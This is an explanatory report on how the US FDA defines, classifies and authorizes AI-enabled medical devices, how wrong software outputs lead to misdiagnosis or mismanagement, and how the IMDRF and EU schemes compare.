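# Prescription and regulatory requirements for AI-enabled medical devices, and the risk of misdiagnosis or mismanagement

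## What makes software a medical device, and who may use it

An AI-enabled medical device uses artificial intelligence for at least part of its function. Most of those on the American market work with medical images, for example by marking a possible tumor on a scan. Others analyze heart rhythms, look for polyps during a colonoscopy or test for sleep apnea at home. Errors can harm patients indirectly. A missed tumor delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

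In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for limiting that harm. It assigns each device to one of three risk classes, which largely determines what the maker must prove before selling it, and decides whether patients can obtain the device without a licensed practitioner. Software is subject to these decisions only if it is legally a device, and a great deal of health software is not.

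### The legal definition and intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA its powers, defines a device with a list that suits hardware, from "an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant" to any "similar or related article". Software qualifies through its purpose. The definition covers articles intended for "use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or for the "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". It also covers articles meant to affect the structure or a function of the body, provided that they do not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug would. Technical sophistication is not a criterion, so even a crude program can be a device if it has a medical purpose.

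Regulators call this purpose the product's intended use. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, defines the term as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. Evidence of that intent can come from the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances of its distribution. A small-print disclaimer of medical use is therefore not necessarily decisive if the design and advertising suggest a medical purpose.

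Suppose a company builds an app that plays breathing exercises and asks users each evening how they feel. If the company sells it as a way to unwind after work, the app is not a device, because Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The same app is a device if the company sells it as a treatment for panic disorder. If the company then deleted the words "panic disorder" from its website but kept supplying the app to psychiatric clinics for their patients, that distribution would still be evidence of a medical purpose.

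Real products often mix the two kinds of claim. *Navigating the U.S. regulatory landscape for neurologic digital health technologies* describes a company that offers consumers a suite of apps for neurological assessment. The company says the apps "measure your memory, motor skills, walking ability, and more", which might appeal to anyone curious about their health. It also promotes them for monitoring a specific disease, multiple sclerosis. The company stated that its multiple sclerosis app had "Class I clearance" from the FDA, but products in class I, the lowest risk class, usually do not need to notify the agency before going on sale. A consumer could easily take that phrase as proof that the FDA had tested the app.

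The definition applies to each function of a program separately. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a tool that transcribes a doctor's notes. Transcription alone would probably fall outside the FDA's authority. If an ordinary software update lets the tool suggest diagnoses or treatments, those functions could count as a medical device, but the legal status of the transcription would not change.

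A maker seeking authorization must also state the device's indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients it is meant for. Intended use is broader than an indication. For example, delivering behavioral therapy would be an intended use, and treating insomnia in adults would be an indication. Each digital mental health device the FDA has authorized so far is indicated for a specific condition. Such narrow indications matter because evidence from adults with insomnia does not show that a program is safe for a teenager with an eating disorder. A chatbot that will talk about any complaint fits this scheme badly, and the FDA asked its committee whether such a product would have one indication or many.

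### What the FDA reviews and what it leaves alone

Regulators distinguish two kinds of medical software. Software as a medical device, such as a program for measuring tumors, has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. It runs on an ordinary phone, computer or cloud server. Other software is built into a physical device and helps it work, like the AI in a handheld ultrasound probe that helps the operator capture a good image. Both kinds can use AI, and device law covers both.

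Among software that meets the definition of a device, the FDA focuses on functions that could endanger a patient if they failed, and makers need authorization for most of these before the first sale. Other software is legally a device but poses little risk, and the FDA says it does not currently intend to enforce the requirements for it, a policy called enforcement discretion. The agency's examples include an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis who want to keep up their coping skills, and one that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. Makers of such software need not apply for review or register with the agency.

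In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several software functions from the definition of a device. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them as hospital administration, healthy living unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, the storage and display of certain data, and some software that advises health professionals. The FDA can end its enforcement discretion for the coping-skills app, but it cannot bring an excluded function back under device law by changing its policy.

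People who download an app can seldom tell which of these categories it falls into. By some estimates, tens of thousands of apps monitor or support mental health, but in November 2025 the FDA counted fewer than twenty authorized digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. The agency acknowledged that the mixture of medical devices and wellness apps confuses users. Some developers contribute to this confusion. Sandalow and colleagues report that these developers avoid explicit medical claims, or present their products as wellness tools, to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and that consumers may not realize the agency has not reviewed the products.

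### Diagnosis, treatment and the route to the patient

The November 2025 committee paper distinguishes diagnostics from therapeutics among software that comes under review. It defines both for psychiatry, but the distinction applies to the rest of medicine too.

Software is diagnostic if it contributes to the assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis of a patient, even if it does not name a disease. One type of device analyzes data about a child and gives the clinician a statistical estimate of whether the child may have autism spectrum disorder. Another records how a person performs on an attention task and reports measures of impulsivity and inattention. Clinicians use these measures when assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the device does not indicate whether the person has it. The results of the two devices require different amounts of interpretation, so the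 opportunities for error also differ.

Therapeutic software delivers, sets or adjusts treatment. The FDA includes both programs that provide a therapy on their own and those that supplement other care. Its example is computerized behavioral therapy, which a patient uses for a specific diagnosis under a mental health prescriber's supervision, alongside usual care. Because the software's output is all or part of the treatment, a flaw may show up as a patient who fails to improve, without any single wrong answer to find.

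Either kind of software can be a prescription or an over-the-counter device. A prescription device is one that US law treats as safe only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. The term can also cover software that patients never handle, such as a hospital's image-analysis program. An over-the-counter device may go directly to consumers because its maker has shown the FDA that they can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber. Makers may design diagnostic results for patients, caregivers or clinicians to interpret, so whether software diagnoses or treats does not determine whether its users are professionals or lay people.

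### The devices authorized so far

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and the total has grown quickly. The agency put it at "over 1200" in November 2025. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analyzed the version online in mid-October 2026 and found 1,614 authorizations between September 1995 and the end of June 2026. The FDA issued 18 of them in 2016, 114 in 2020, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. Three-fifths of the list dates from 2023 or later.

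These are authorizations, and a new version of a product may need its own. When Alshahrani merged the versions, 1,195 distinct devices remained. Published totals also vary with the date of the count, because the FDA adds some devices to the list only after it has released the summary of its decision. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, for instance, gives a total of 1,430 up to December 2025. The FDA describes the list as incomplete. It finds the devices mainly by searching its own documents for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose paperwork barely mentions AI.

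The specialty panel that led each review gives a rough guide to where in medicine the devices belong. The figures below are from Alshahrani.

| Review panel | Authorizations | Share | Typical products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76.2% | Detecting findings on scans, improving images |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 9.5% | Analysis of electrocardiograms |
| Neurology | 73 | 4.5% | Surgical navigation, brain-wave and sleep analysis |
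| Anesthesiology | 30 | 1.9% | Home sleep apnea tests, lung sound analysis |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 27 | 1.7% | Polyp detection |
| Hematology | 22 | 1.4% | Laboratory devices |
| Twelve other panels | 78 | 4.8% | Pathology, eye care, dentistry and others |

Radiology's share peaked at about 86% in 2020–2022 and has since fallen, although the number of radiology devices is still rising. About a quarter of entries are imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, with AI functions built in. Clinicians may not notice AI that is built into a scanner, even if they would question a separate AI program.

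No comparable figure exists for prescription status. The list gives each device's decision date, submission number, name, company, review panel and product code, but not whether it needs a prescription. The FDA says only that most of the digital mental health devices it has authorized are prescription devices, and those do not use AI. For AI-enabled devices, the specialties offer indirect evidence. Hospitals and clinics buy CT scanners and the programs that interpret their images, and professionals operate them, so most entries on the list are probably for professional use. Home tests are harder to classify, because a patient may use a device at home that a doctor ordered. A reliable percentage would require checking the entries one by one.

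Authorization is also weaker evidence of benefit than many patients probably assume. About 96% of the entries went through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would miss studies that companies neither registered nor published, but those can't fully explain such a large gap between the number of devices authorized and the number tested.

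By September 2026 the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The Congressional Research Service was more cautious in June, writing that the agency did not appear to have authorized one. Some caution is reasonable because the agency's list of AI-enabled devices has no field for such devices. People who describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot are using software that has not been through device review for that purpose.

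### The same error in different hands

A program that assesses photographs of moles for cancer might wrongly classify a melanoma as benign. A dermatologist who has examined the mole may distrust the result and take a biopsy anyway, so the error does the patient no harm. A busier doctor may accept the result and send the patient home. A patient using the program alone on a phone may cancel the appointment at which a doctor would have seen the mole. If a system schedules or cancels follow-up by itself, the result may go unseen.

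The FDA has begun to take this into account for generative AI. A discussion paper it released in August 2026 places software functions on two scales, one for the consequence of relying on a wrong output and one for what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four steps of the second scale: functions that do not direct the user toward an action, functions that do, functions that act under a clinician's supervision, and functions that act with full autonomy. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, compares the two scales to the severity and probability of harm in conventional risk analysis. As software becomes more autonomous, fewer people are in a position to stop a mistake, so a given error becomes more likely to injure someone.

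The FDA's discussion paper is a request for comment and is not binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices and how the two scales relate to the existing risk classes. For older kinds of software as well as generative AI, the harm from a wrong output depends on who receives it and what that person does next, but the FDA has to set a device's risk class and prescription status before it can observe either.

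## How a wrong output becomes harm to a patient

Most medical software never touches the patient, so any injury it causes usually results from something a patient or clinician did, or failed to do, because of its output. Misdiagnosis is a diagnosis that is wrong, missed or late. Mismanagement is care that is wrong, missing, late or wrongly dosed. Misdiagnosis often leads to mismanagement, but mismanagement can also follow a correct diagnosis.

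### Errors in diagnosis

The simplest misdiagnosis is a missed condition. For example, a program that checks chest scans might report a scan as normal when it shows a small lung tumor, and a doctor might find the tumor a year later, after it has spread.

A home heart monitor can give a false alarm, reporting atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, in someone whose rhythm is normal. This misdiagnosis may lead to weeks of tests, or to mismanagement if the person starts taking an unnecessary blood thinner, which can cause bleeding.

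False alarms can be very common. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* describes a trial of a monitor that detects possible atrial fibrillation in older adults in Japan with high blood pressure. Over three months, 1,700 of the 3,820 participants received at least one alert. Physicians who read the recordings confirmed the condition in 220 of those 1,700, about 13%. Each person was recorded many times over the three months, so even a low error rate per recording could produce many false alarms.

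Software can also name the wrong condition. Someone who feels tired and low and is gaining weight might have an underactive thyroid, but a chatbot diagnoses depression. The patient now has a diagnosis and perhaps a treatment, so nobody looks for the thyroid disease. Scott (2025) lists this hazard for mental health chatbots in *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides for the agency's digital health committee. The chatbots may miss medical conditions that resemble mental illness, and no clinician examines the patient in person.

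Sometimes the software's output is correct but the user misunderstands it. For example, a parent may take a child's poor score on an attention test as a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which the test does not provide. *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), another presentation to the same committee, distinguishes incorrect analyses by the software from misinterpretation and overreliance by its users. Both can lead to a wrong or late diagnosis.

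A missing output can be as harmful as a wrong one. Suppose a hospital uses a program that alerts specialists when a brain scan shows signs of a stroke. If the staff have come to depend on its alerts and the program stops working overnight, a scan that needs attention within minutes may wait for hours.

### Errors in care

Software that names the right condition can still lead to harmful mismanagement if it gets the urgency wrong. A symptom checker might correctly suggest appendicitis but advise the user to see a doctor within the week, and the appendix bursts in the meantime. Software can also overstate urgency. If it sends someone with a pulled muscle to the emergency department, the patient loses a night and may have an unnecessary scan.

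A wrong output can harm even a correctly diagnosed patient by leading to the wrong treatment or dose. When the FDA classified a glucose monitor called Eversense AP, it warned that falsely high or low readings, or inaccurate alerts, could lead to inappropriate treatment decisions. A person with diabetes who sees a falsely high reading might take too much insulin and lose consciousness as their blood sugar drops.

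A weak treatment can also do harm if it takes the place of an effective one. Someone with major depression might rely on a therapy app that barely helps, and put off seeing a psychiatrist or stop taking an antidepressant. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a speaker's warning that generative AI could divert people from proven treatments. This harm is hard to detect because many people with depression don't get better for other reasons.

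The most serious error mental health software can make is failing to recognize a crisis. For example, a user writes that they have saved up enough pills to end their life, and the program continues with a lesson on sleep habits. Scott distinguishes missing a crisis from responding to it inadequately. Missing it means misdiagnosing the patient's present state, even if the diagnosis of depression is correct. A program that recognizes the danger but offers only a breathing exercise has mismanaged it. The FDA treats early recognition of patients who need a higher level of care as part of adequate psychiatric treatment, so a therapy program that misses these patients can be inadequate even if its exercises work well.

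### From output to injury

The main international standard for managing these risks is ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as one that exposes people to a hazard, and harm as the injury or damage itself, so a wrong output does not count as harm unless it leads to injury or damage.

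In the atrial fibrillation example, the software issues a false alert. A doctor concludes that the patient has the condition and prescribes a blood thinner. The drug injures the patient if it causes a serious bleed. If the doctor had dismissed the alert, the software's error would not have harmed the patient.

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability of harm can be much lower than the probability of a wrong output. Suppose the monitor wrongly alerts 100 of 1,000 patients. Doctors believe 20 of these alerts and prescribe a blood thinner to half of those patients, and one of the ten has a serious bleed. The software was wrong about one patient in ten but contributed to injury in one in a thousand. If the doctors had believed all 100 alerts and everything else had stayed the same, including the software's accuracy, five patients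 would have had a serious bleed.

Makers have to estimate both the severity and the probability of harm, and there is no fixed rule for weighing one against the other. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious bleed might be less acceptable than a one-in-ten chance of a headache. The standard requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. It also covers misuse arising from readily predictable human behavior, by professionals as well as lay people. A company that sells its program only to dermatologists still has to consider that some of them will follow the result without examining the mole.

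These estimates are hard to make for new products. Scott applied the standard to three hazards of generative AI in mental health care: missed crises, medical illness mistaken for mental illness, and wrong therapeutic content. For missed crises, she suggested an escalation plan and automatic detection of emergencies. For the other two, she entered only a question mark in the space for a control. Injury reports can correct a maker's estimates after release, but the first patients use the device before those reports exist.

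### Where someone can stop the error

A clinician can overrule a wrong output before it affects a decision. Clinicians often have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's history or how a lump feels, but they do not always use it to overrule a wrong result.

Labeling, which includes the instructions and warnings, can reduce the number of wrong outputs by keeping the software away from people for whom it may be unreliable. For example, an Apple Watch feature checks 30 days of data from the watch's optical heart sensor for signs of high blood pressure, or hypertension. According to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025), the company intends the feature for people aged 22 or older who are not pregnant and have never been diagnosed with hypertension. Labeling can also explain what a result means, but this helps only if people read and follow it.

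A second test can catch the error before it leads to treatment. The watch does not measure blood pressure. Its alert tells the wearer to take readings at home for seven days and consult a doctor, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. In University of Utah Health (2026), a researcher also advises confirming the diagnosis with a home monitor or with ambulatory monitoring, in which the patient wears a device that takes readings through the day. If the readings are normal, the false alarm has caused the wearer a week of minor inconvenience and some worry.

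These safeguards work much better against false alarms than against misses. An alert gives people a reason to check, and most treatments that are dangerous require a doctor, who can check again. When the software misses a condition, the user sees a normal result or no alert, and neither prompts a second test. A clinician who already suspects the disease may order one anyway, but a person using the software alone probably won't seek one.

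Too many false alarms can also lead clinicians to miss real problems. The speaker who warned about diversion from proven treatments told the FDA committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. A clinician who has seen 20 false alerts in a shift may dismiss a correct one.

### The same test in a clinic and among the public

Removing the prescriber removes a possible check on the software's errors. It also changes who uses the software, which changes what its results mean even if its accuracy stays the same.

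Two measures of a test's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Patients instead need the predictive value, which is the chance that their own result is correct. It depends on how common the condition is among the people tested.

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors use it on 10,000 patients whose symptoms suggest the condition, and 30% of them have it. Of the 3,000 patients with the condition, the test flags 2,700 and misses 300. It also flags 10% of the 7,000 patients without the condition, or 700 false alarms. So 3,400 patients receive a positive result, and it is correct for 79% of them.

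The company then sells the test directly to the public, where 1% of people have the condition, so 100 of the next 10,000 users have it. The test flags 90 of them and misses ten, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 people without the condition. Only 8% of positive results are now correct.

| Per 10,000 people tested | Patients a doctor selected | General public |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 3,000 | 100 |
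| Correct positives | 2,700 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 300 | 10 |
| False alarms | 700 | 990 |
| Correct negatives | 6,300 | 8,910 |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 79% | 8% |
| Chance that a negative result is correct | 95% | 99.9% |

The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

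The test makes 1,000 errors in each group. Among the selected patients, 300 of those errors are misses, which could delay treatment. Among the public, 990 are false alarms, which could lead to needless worry, tests and treatment. The public gets about 11 false alarms for every case found, while the clinic gets about one for every four cases found. Removing the prescriber therefore changes the mix of harms even if the error rate stays the same. The total number of errors may also grow, because far more people can use an over-the-counter product. Among a million users, the test would produce 99,000 false alarms and 1,000 misses.

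If the 1,080 people in the general public with positive results took a second test of the same accuracy, with errors unrelated to those of the first, false alarms would fall from 990 to 99. The second test would also wrongly clear nine of the 90 people who had the condition. A person with two positive results would still have only a 45% chance of having it. To match the clinic's 79% with a single test, the maker would have to raise specificity to about 99.8%. Makers can often do this by flagging only the clearest cases, but the test then misses more people who have the condition.

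The calculation assumes that sensitivity is the same in both groups, but it is often lower among the public. Patients whom doctors select tend to have symptoms and more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, while cases among the public may be earlier and milder. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the test would miss 30 of the 100 cases instead of 10. Specificity may be higher among the public, because people without the disease are less likely than clinic patients to have another condition that causes a false positive.

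Makers can't assume that a result from one group applies to another. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* describes the sensitivity of smartwatches for atrial fibrillation in different populations as unknown. Atrial fibrillation mostly affects older people, but the average age in three large studies of smartwatch and fitness-tracker owners ranged from about 35 to 47.

Some people buy an over-the-counter test because they have symptoms, so users are not a random sample of the public. Some conditions, such as hypertension, are also common in the whole population. When Apple validated its watch's hypertension feature, it found a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%, according to the AAFP. In a letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jordana Cohen and colleagues combined these figures with survey data representing 127 million American adults. ConsultantLive,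 a news site for clinicians, reports that an alert would be correct 69% of the time and the absence of an alert 79% of the time.

Those percentages imply that about 29% of the people in the analysis had hypertension. At that rate, for every 10,000 users, the watch would miss roughly 1,700 cases and raise about 550 false alarms, a ratio of about three to one even though no doctor selected the users. The greater danger here is false reassurance, which the University of Pennsylvania also emphasizes in its account of the letter.

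The predictive values also vary by age and by race and ethnicity. Among adults under 30, an alert raises the chance of hypertension from 14% to 47%, so it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. At 60 and over, an alert raises the chance from 45% to 81%, but a person who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of hypertension. Without an alert, the chance is 26% for non-Hispanic Black adults and 17% for Hispanic adults, according to the University of Utah. These figures are consistent with a single sensitivity and specificity for everyone, so they would be inaccurate if the watch worked less well in some groups.

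### How the FDA lists the risks

When the FDA classifies a new type of device, it publishes an order listing the "risks to health" it has identified and the measures meant to reduce each one. Two of these orders show how differently the FDA describes the risks of diagnosis and treatment. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) covers software-aided devices that help physicians trained in skin cancer assess suspicious skin lesions. *Medical Devices; Neurological Devices; Classification of the Digital Therapy Device* (2024) covers software that treats ADHD. The first such device was EndeavorRx, a video game for children.

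| Kind of harm | Skin-lesion devices | ADHD therapy software |
|---|---|---|
| Missed condition | Late diagnosis and treatment, which may allow the cancer to worsen | Not listed |
| False alarm | Unnecessary biopsies, more frequent screening | Not listed |
| Wrong condition named | Included under false results | Not listed |
| Urgency misjudged | Only as a delay after a false negative | Not listed |
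| Wrong treatment or dose | Inappropriate treatment after a false positive | Not listed |
| Weak treatment displaces an effective one | Not listed | Ineffective treatment that leaves symptoms worse or uncontrolled |
| Correct output misread | Included under use error, with overreliance | Not listed |
| No output when needed | Missing or delayed output | Software failure that delays access |
| Crisis not recognized | Not listed | Not listed |
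| Injury from the device itself | Shock, burns, eye injury, skin reaction, infection | Dizziness, headache, seizure, screen addiction, poor sleep |

The risks of the skin-lesion devices mostly follow from a false result. The ADHD software gives no result that could be true or false, so the FDA lists its risks as ineffective treatment and side effects. Side effects such as dizziness can occur even when the software works as intended. The ADHD order does not list the software taking the place of better care as a separate risk, but it requires warnings that the software is not a standalone therapy or a substitute for the patient's medication.

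The skin-lesion order groups several different problems under broad risk headings. The advisory panel wanted the FDA to add bias against some groups of patients, psychological effects and poor user training to the list of risks. The agency agreed that these were real risks but counted them under false results, use error and device failure. It also added requirements to test the devices across ages, skin types and parts of the body. The broad headings keep the list short, but a reader could easily overlook that a device may work worse on darker skin.

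The order also limits the devices to lesions that a physician already finds suspicious, a setting where skin cancer is relatively common. The physician must combine the output with other information before deciding what to do. The FDA requires at least 90% sensitivity for the lesions most likely to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure, but sets no minimum for specificity. Omitting that minimum makes sense if the alternative is often a biopsy anyway, but less sense for an app that millions of people would point at ordinary moles. The FDA excluded general screening from the order and said it would need more data to address that use. When it published the order in March 2026, it had not authorized any phone or web app that gives lay people diagnostic information about skin lesions.

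A list of risks written for one product may fit later ones poorly. In 2017 the FDA reviewed reSET, a behavioral therapy program for substance use disorders, and created a device type for such programs. Scott's slides give three risks for this type: ineffective treatment, software failure that delays access, and use error. The same type now includes Rejoyn, a program for people taking medication for major depression. Suicide is a well-known danger of that illness, but the list has no separate entry for a missed suicidal crisis. These are prescription devices, so the FDA can expect a clinician to watch for one.

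## How a risk class is assigned

When the FDA lists a device's risks in a classification order, it must also explain what will control them. If it can't, the device belongs in the highest of three classes, where review is strictest. An American risk class therefore depends on both how much harm a device could do and how well regulators know how to prevent it. The European Union and the main international scheme look mostly at the possible harm, so they can put the same program in a different class.

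### The three American classes

Congress defined the classes in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*. The definitions build on general controls, which are basic duties that apply to almost every device. Makers must register with the FDA, list their devices, follow a quality system, and report injuries, corrections and removals from the market. None of these requires a maker to show the FDA that its product works before the first sale.

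Class I is for devices that general controls alone make reasonably safe and effective. Most can go on sale without review. The Pew Charitable Trusts explainer *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* gives the example of software that only displays a glucose monitor's readings.

Class II is for devices that need more than general controls, provided the FDA knows enough to write special controls for them. Special controls are requirements on testing, evidence and labeling for one type of device. They might require a maker to test its software on patients of different ages, warn users about patient groups for whom it is unreliable, or keep collecting data after release. Software that flags suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist is usually in this class.

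A device belongs in class III if it meets two conditions. First, regulators lack the information to be confident that general and special controls would be enough. Second, the device supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A poorly understood device that could do little harm can therefore go into class I, and a dangerous device can leave class III once regulators learn how to control its risks.

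The March 2026 order moved the skin-lesion devices out of class III because the FDA decided that it now had enough information to write special controls for them, even though melanoma was no less dangerous than before. The FDA had approved two of these devices. MelaFind, approved in 2011, images a lesion at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, measures the skin's electrical resistance. For its decision, the FDA drew on MelaFind's approval file, published research, and its own databases of injuries and recalls.

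Most members of the agency's advisory panel had disagreed at their July 2022 meeting. They wanted to know more about how the devices perform in ordinary practice, and some opposed the move altogether. The FDA replied that it does not need real-world data before writing special controls, and that the law allows it to write them from evidence on a single device. Disagreement about the right class for a device that might miss a melanoma can therefore persist even when everyone agrees on how dangerous a missed melanoma is.

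Any type of device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976, when Congress enacted the modern device law, automatically starts in class III, the highest risk class, however harmless it may be. Its maker must either get it moved to a lower class or meet the class III requirements.

### Three routes to market

Most makers of AI-enabled devices avoid class III through 510(k) clearance. The maker chooses a predicate, which is a legally marketed device that does not need premarket approval, and argues that its own device is substantially equivalent to it.

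The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that passes joins the predicate's class and must meet the special controls for that type.

Suppose a company has trained a model to mark possible fractures on wrist X-rays, and an older program already does this with a simpler method. The two programs have the same intended use but different technology, so the company might test how accurately each one marks the same set of X-rays. If the new program also decided which patients could go home without seeing a doctor, it would have a different intended use and would not be equivalent to the older one, however accurate it was.

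The maker has to show that its device is about as good as the predicate, which is easier than showing that patients do better with the device than without it. A mediocre device may therefore pass if its predicate is also mediocre.

De Novo classification is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a guide for applicants, a maker can apply after failing to show equivalence or apply directly. The maker must state whether the device is for prescription or over-the-counter use, propose a class, and explain why the controls for that class would be enough. It must also submit laboratory and software tests, clinical data where relevant, and a description of the likely benefits and risks. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions.

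The agency generally declines a request if the controls would not be enough, if the data do not show whether they would be, or if the probable benefits do not outweigh the probable risks. The device then stays in class III, and the maker cannot legally sell it. The maker can apply for premarket approval or gather more evidence and submit a new request.

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type in its regulations, publishes the special controls, and posts a summary of the evidence. Other makers can then take the less burdensome 510(k) route, using the original device as their predicate, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021).

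Stroke software followed this pattern. ContaCT, a program that looks for signs of a blocked artery on brain scans and texts a specialist, came through De Novo. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes a later program with a similar job, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which the FDA cleared in 2023. The FDA had already decided for ContaCT that special controls could make stroke alerts acceptably safe, so the later company did not have to prove that again. It had to show that its program met the controls and was equivalent to a predicate.

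Devices that stay in class III need premarket approval. The maker must show that its device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison with a predicate. The law calls for well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones where appropriate, although the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence. The maker must also describe its manufacturing methods in full, and the agency often inspects the factory before deciding. After approval, the company files annual reports and needs further approval for many changes. Pew gives the example of Guardian Connect, a glucose monitor that sends readings from a sensor under the skin to a phone. A competitor can't use an approved class III device as a predicate for a 510(k), so it must produce its own evidence.

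### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators from several countries try to align their rules, has a simpler scheme for software. IMDRF (2014) sorts software as a medical device into four categories according to how serious the patient's situation is and how directly the software's information leads to action. Category IV software has the greatest potential impact on patients.

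| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely care is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if an error could lead to an unnecessary intervention, such as a biopsy, or to long-term irreversible consequences, but there is normally time to notice the error. It is non-serious if the condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

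Software counts as treating or diagnosing if people will act on its information immediately or soon. It counts as driving management if it aids diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency, or detects early signs of disease. It counts as informing management if it only sets out options or gathers information, without prompting action soon.

One of the Forum's examples is a program that distinguishes strokes caused by a clot from those caused by bleeding, so that doctors can choose a treatment. That is a diagnosis in a critical situation, so the program is in category IV. If it only flagged which scans a specialist should read first, it would drive management and fall into category III. A program that only collected the patient's earlier records for the specialist would be in category II.

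The matrix does not account for how often software is wrong. A program that misses one stroke in 1,000 and a program that misses one in three would share a category. This is reasonable if regulators use the category to decide how much evidence to demand, since they must decide that before they know the error rate. However, the category also leaves out much of what determines whether an error reaches the patient. IMDRF listed the user's ability to detect a wrong output and the transparency of the software's methods among the influences on safety, but made neither a separate factor in the matrix.

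The Forum makes one exception, treating a serious situation as critical if lay people will use the software without support from specialized professionals. A diagnostic program that would be in category III in a clinic therefore moves to category IV when patients use it alone. Neither the American classes nor the European rule on software has such an automatic increase.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds many of the missing details. It gives regulators and manufacturers a common way to describe software, including software built into physical devices, before they apply their own classification rules. It does not replace the matrix or create new categories.

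The description covers who will use the software, from a patient to a specialist physician, and where. It also covers how late in the patient's care the output arrives and whether it supports or replaces an existing step. A warning that prompts further tests leaves more chances to correct a mistake than a dose calculated just before an injection.

The Forum also distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. Non-autonomous software helps a user reach a decision. Supervised software acts without waiting for approval, but a user can intervene or stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, and fully autonomous software affects the next clinical step without user intervention. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI also includes autonomy in one of its two scales.

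The Forum's example of conditional autonomy is a program that clears normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. This could save a great deal of work, but the clinician would see the program's false alarms and not the abnormal findings it wrongly cleared.

Makers should also describe how well users can evaluate the software's reasoning and how the software will change. Some programs could retrain themselves on new data, while others change only when the maker or user updates them. An update may affect one patient, one clinic or every user in a country.

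IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as different devices if their intended contexts of use differ. By that reasoning, a program that assesses moles for dermatologists and the same program for the public are different devices. IMDRF does not specify how much weight to give each feature, so a regulator could describe the two programs very differently and still put them in the same class.

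### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. A notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it can go on sale. Notified bodies are independent organizations that national authorities designate for this work, so no single European agency does the FDA's job.

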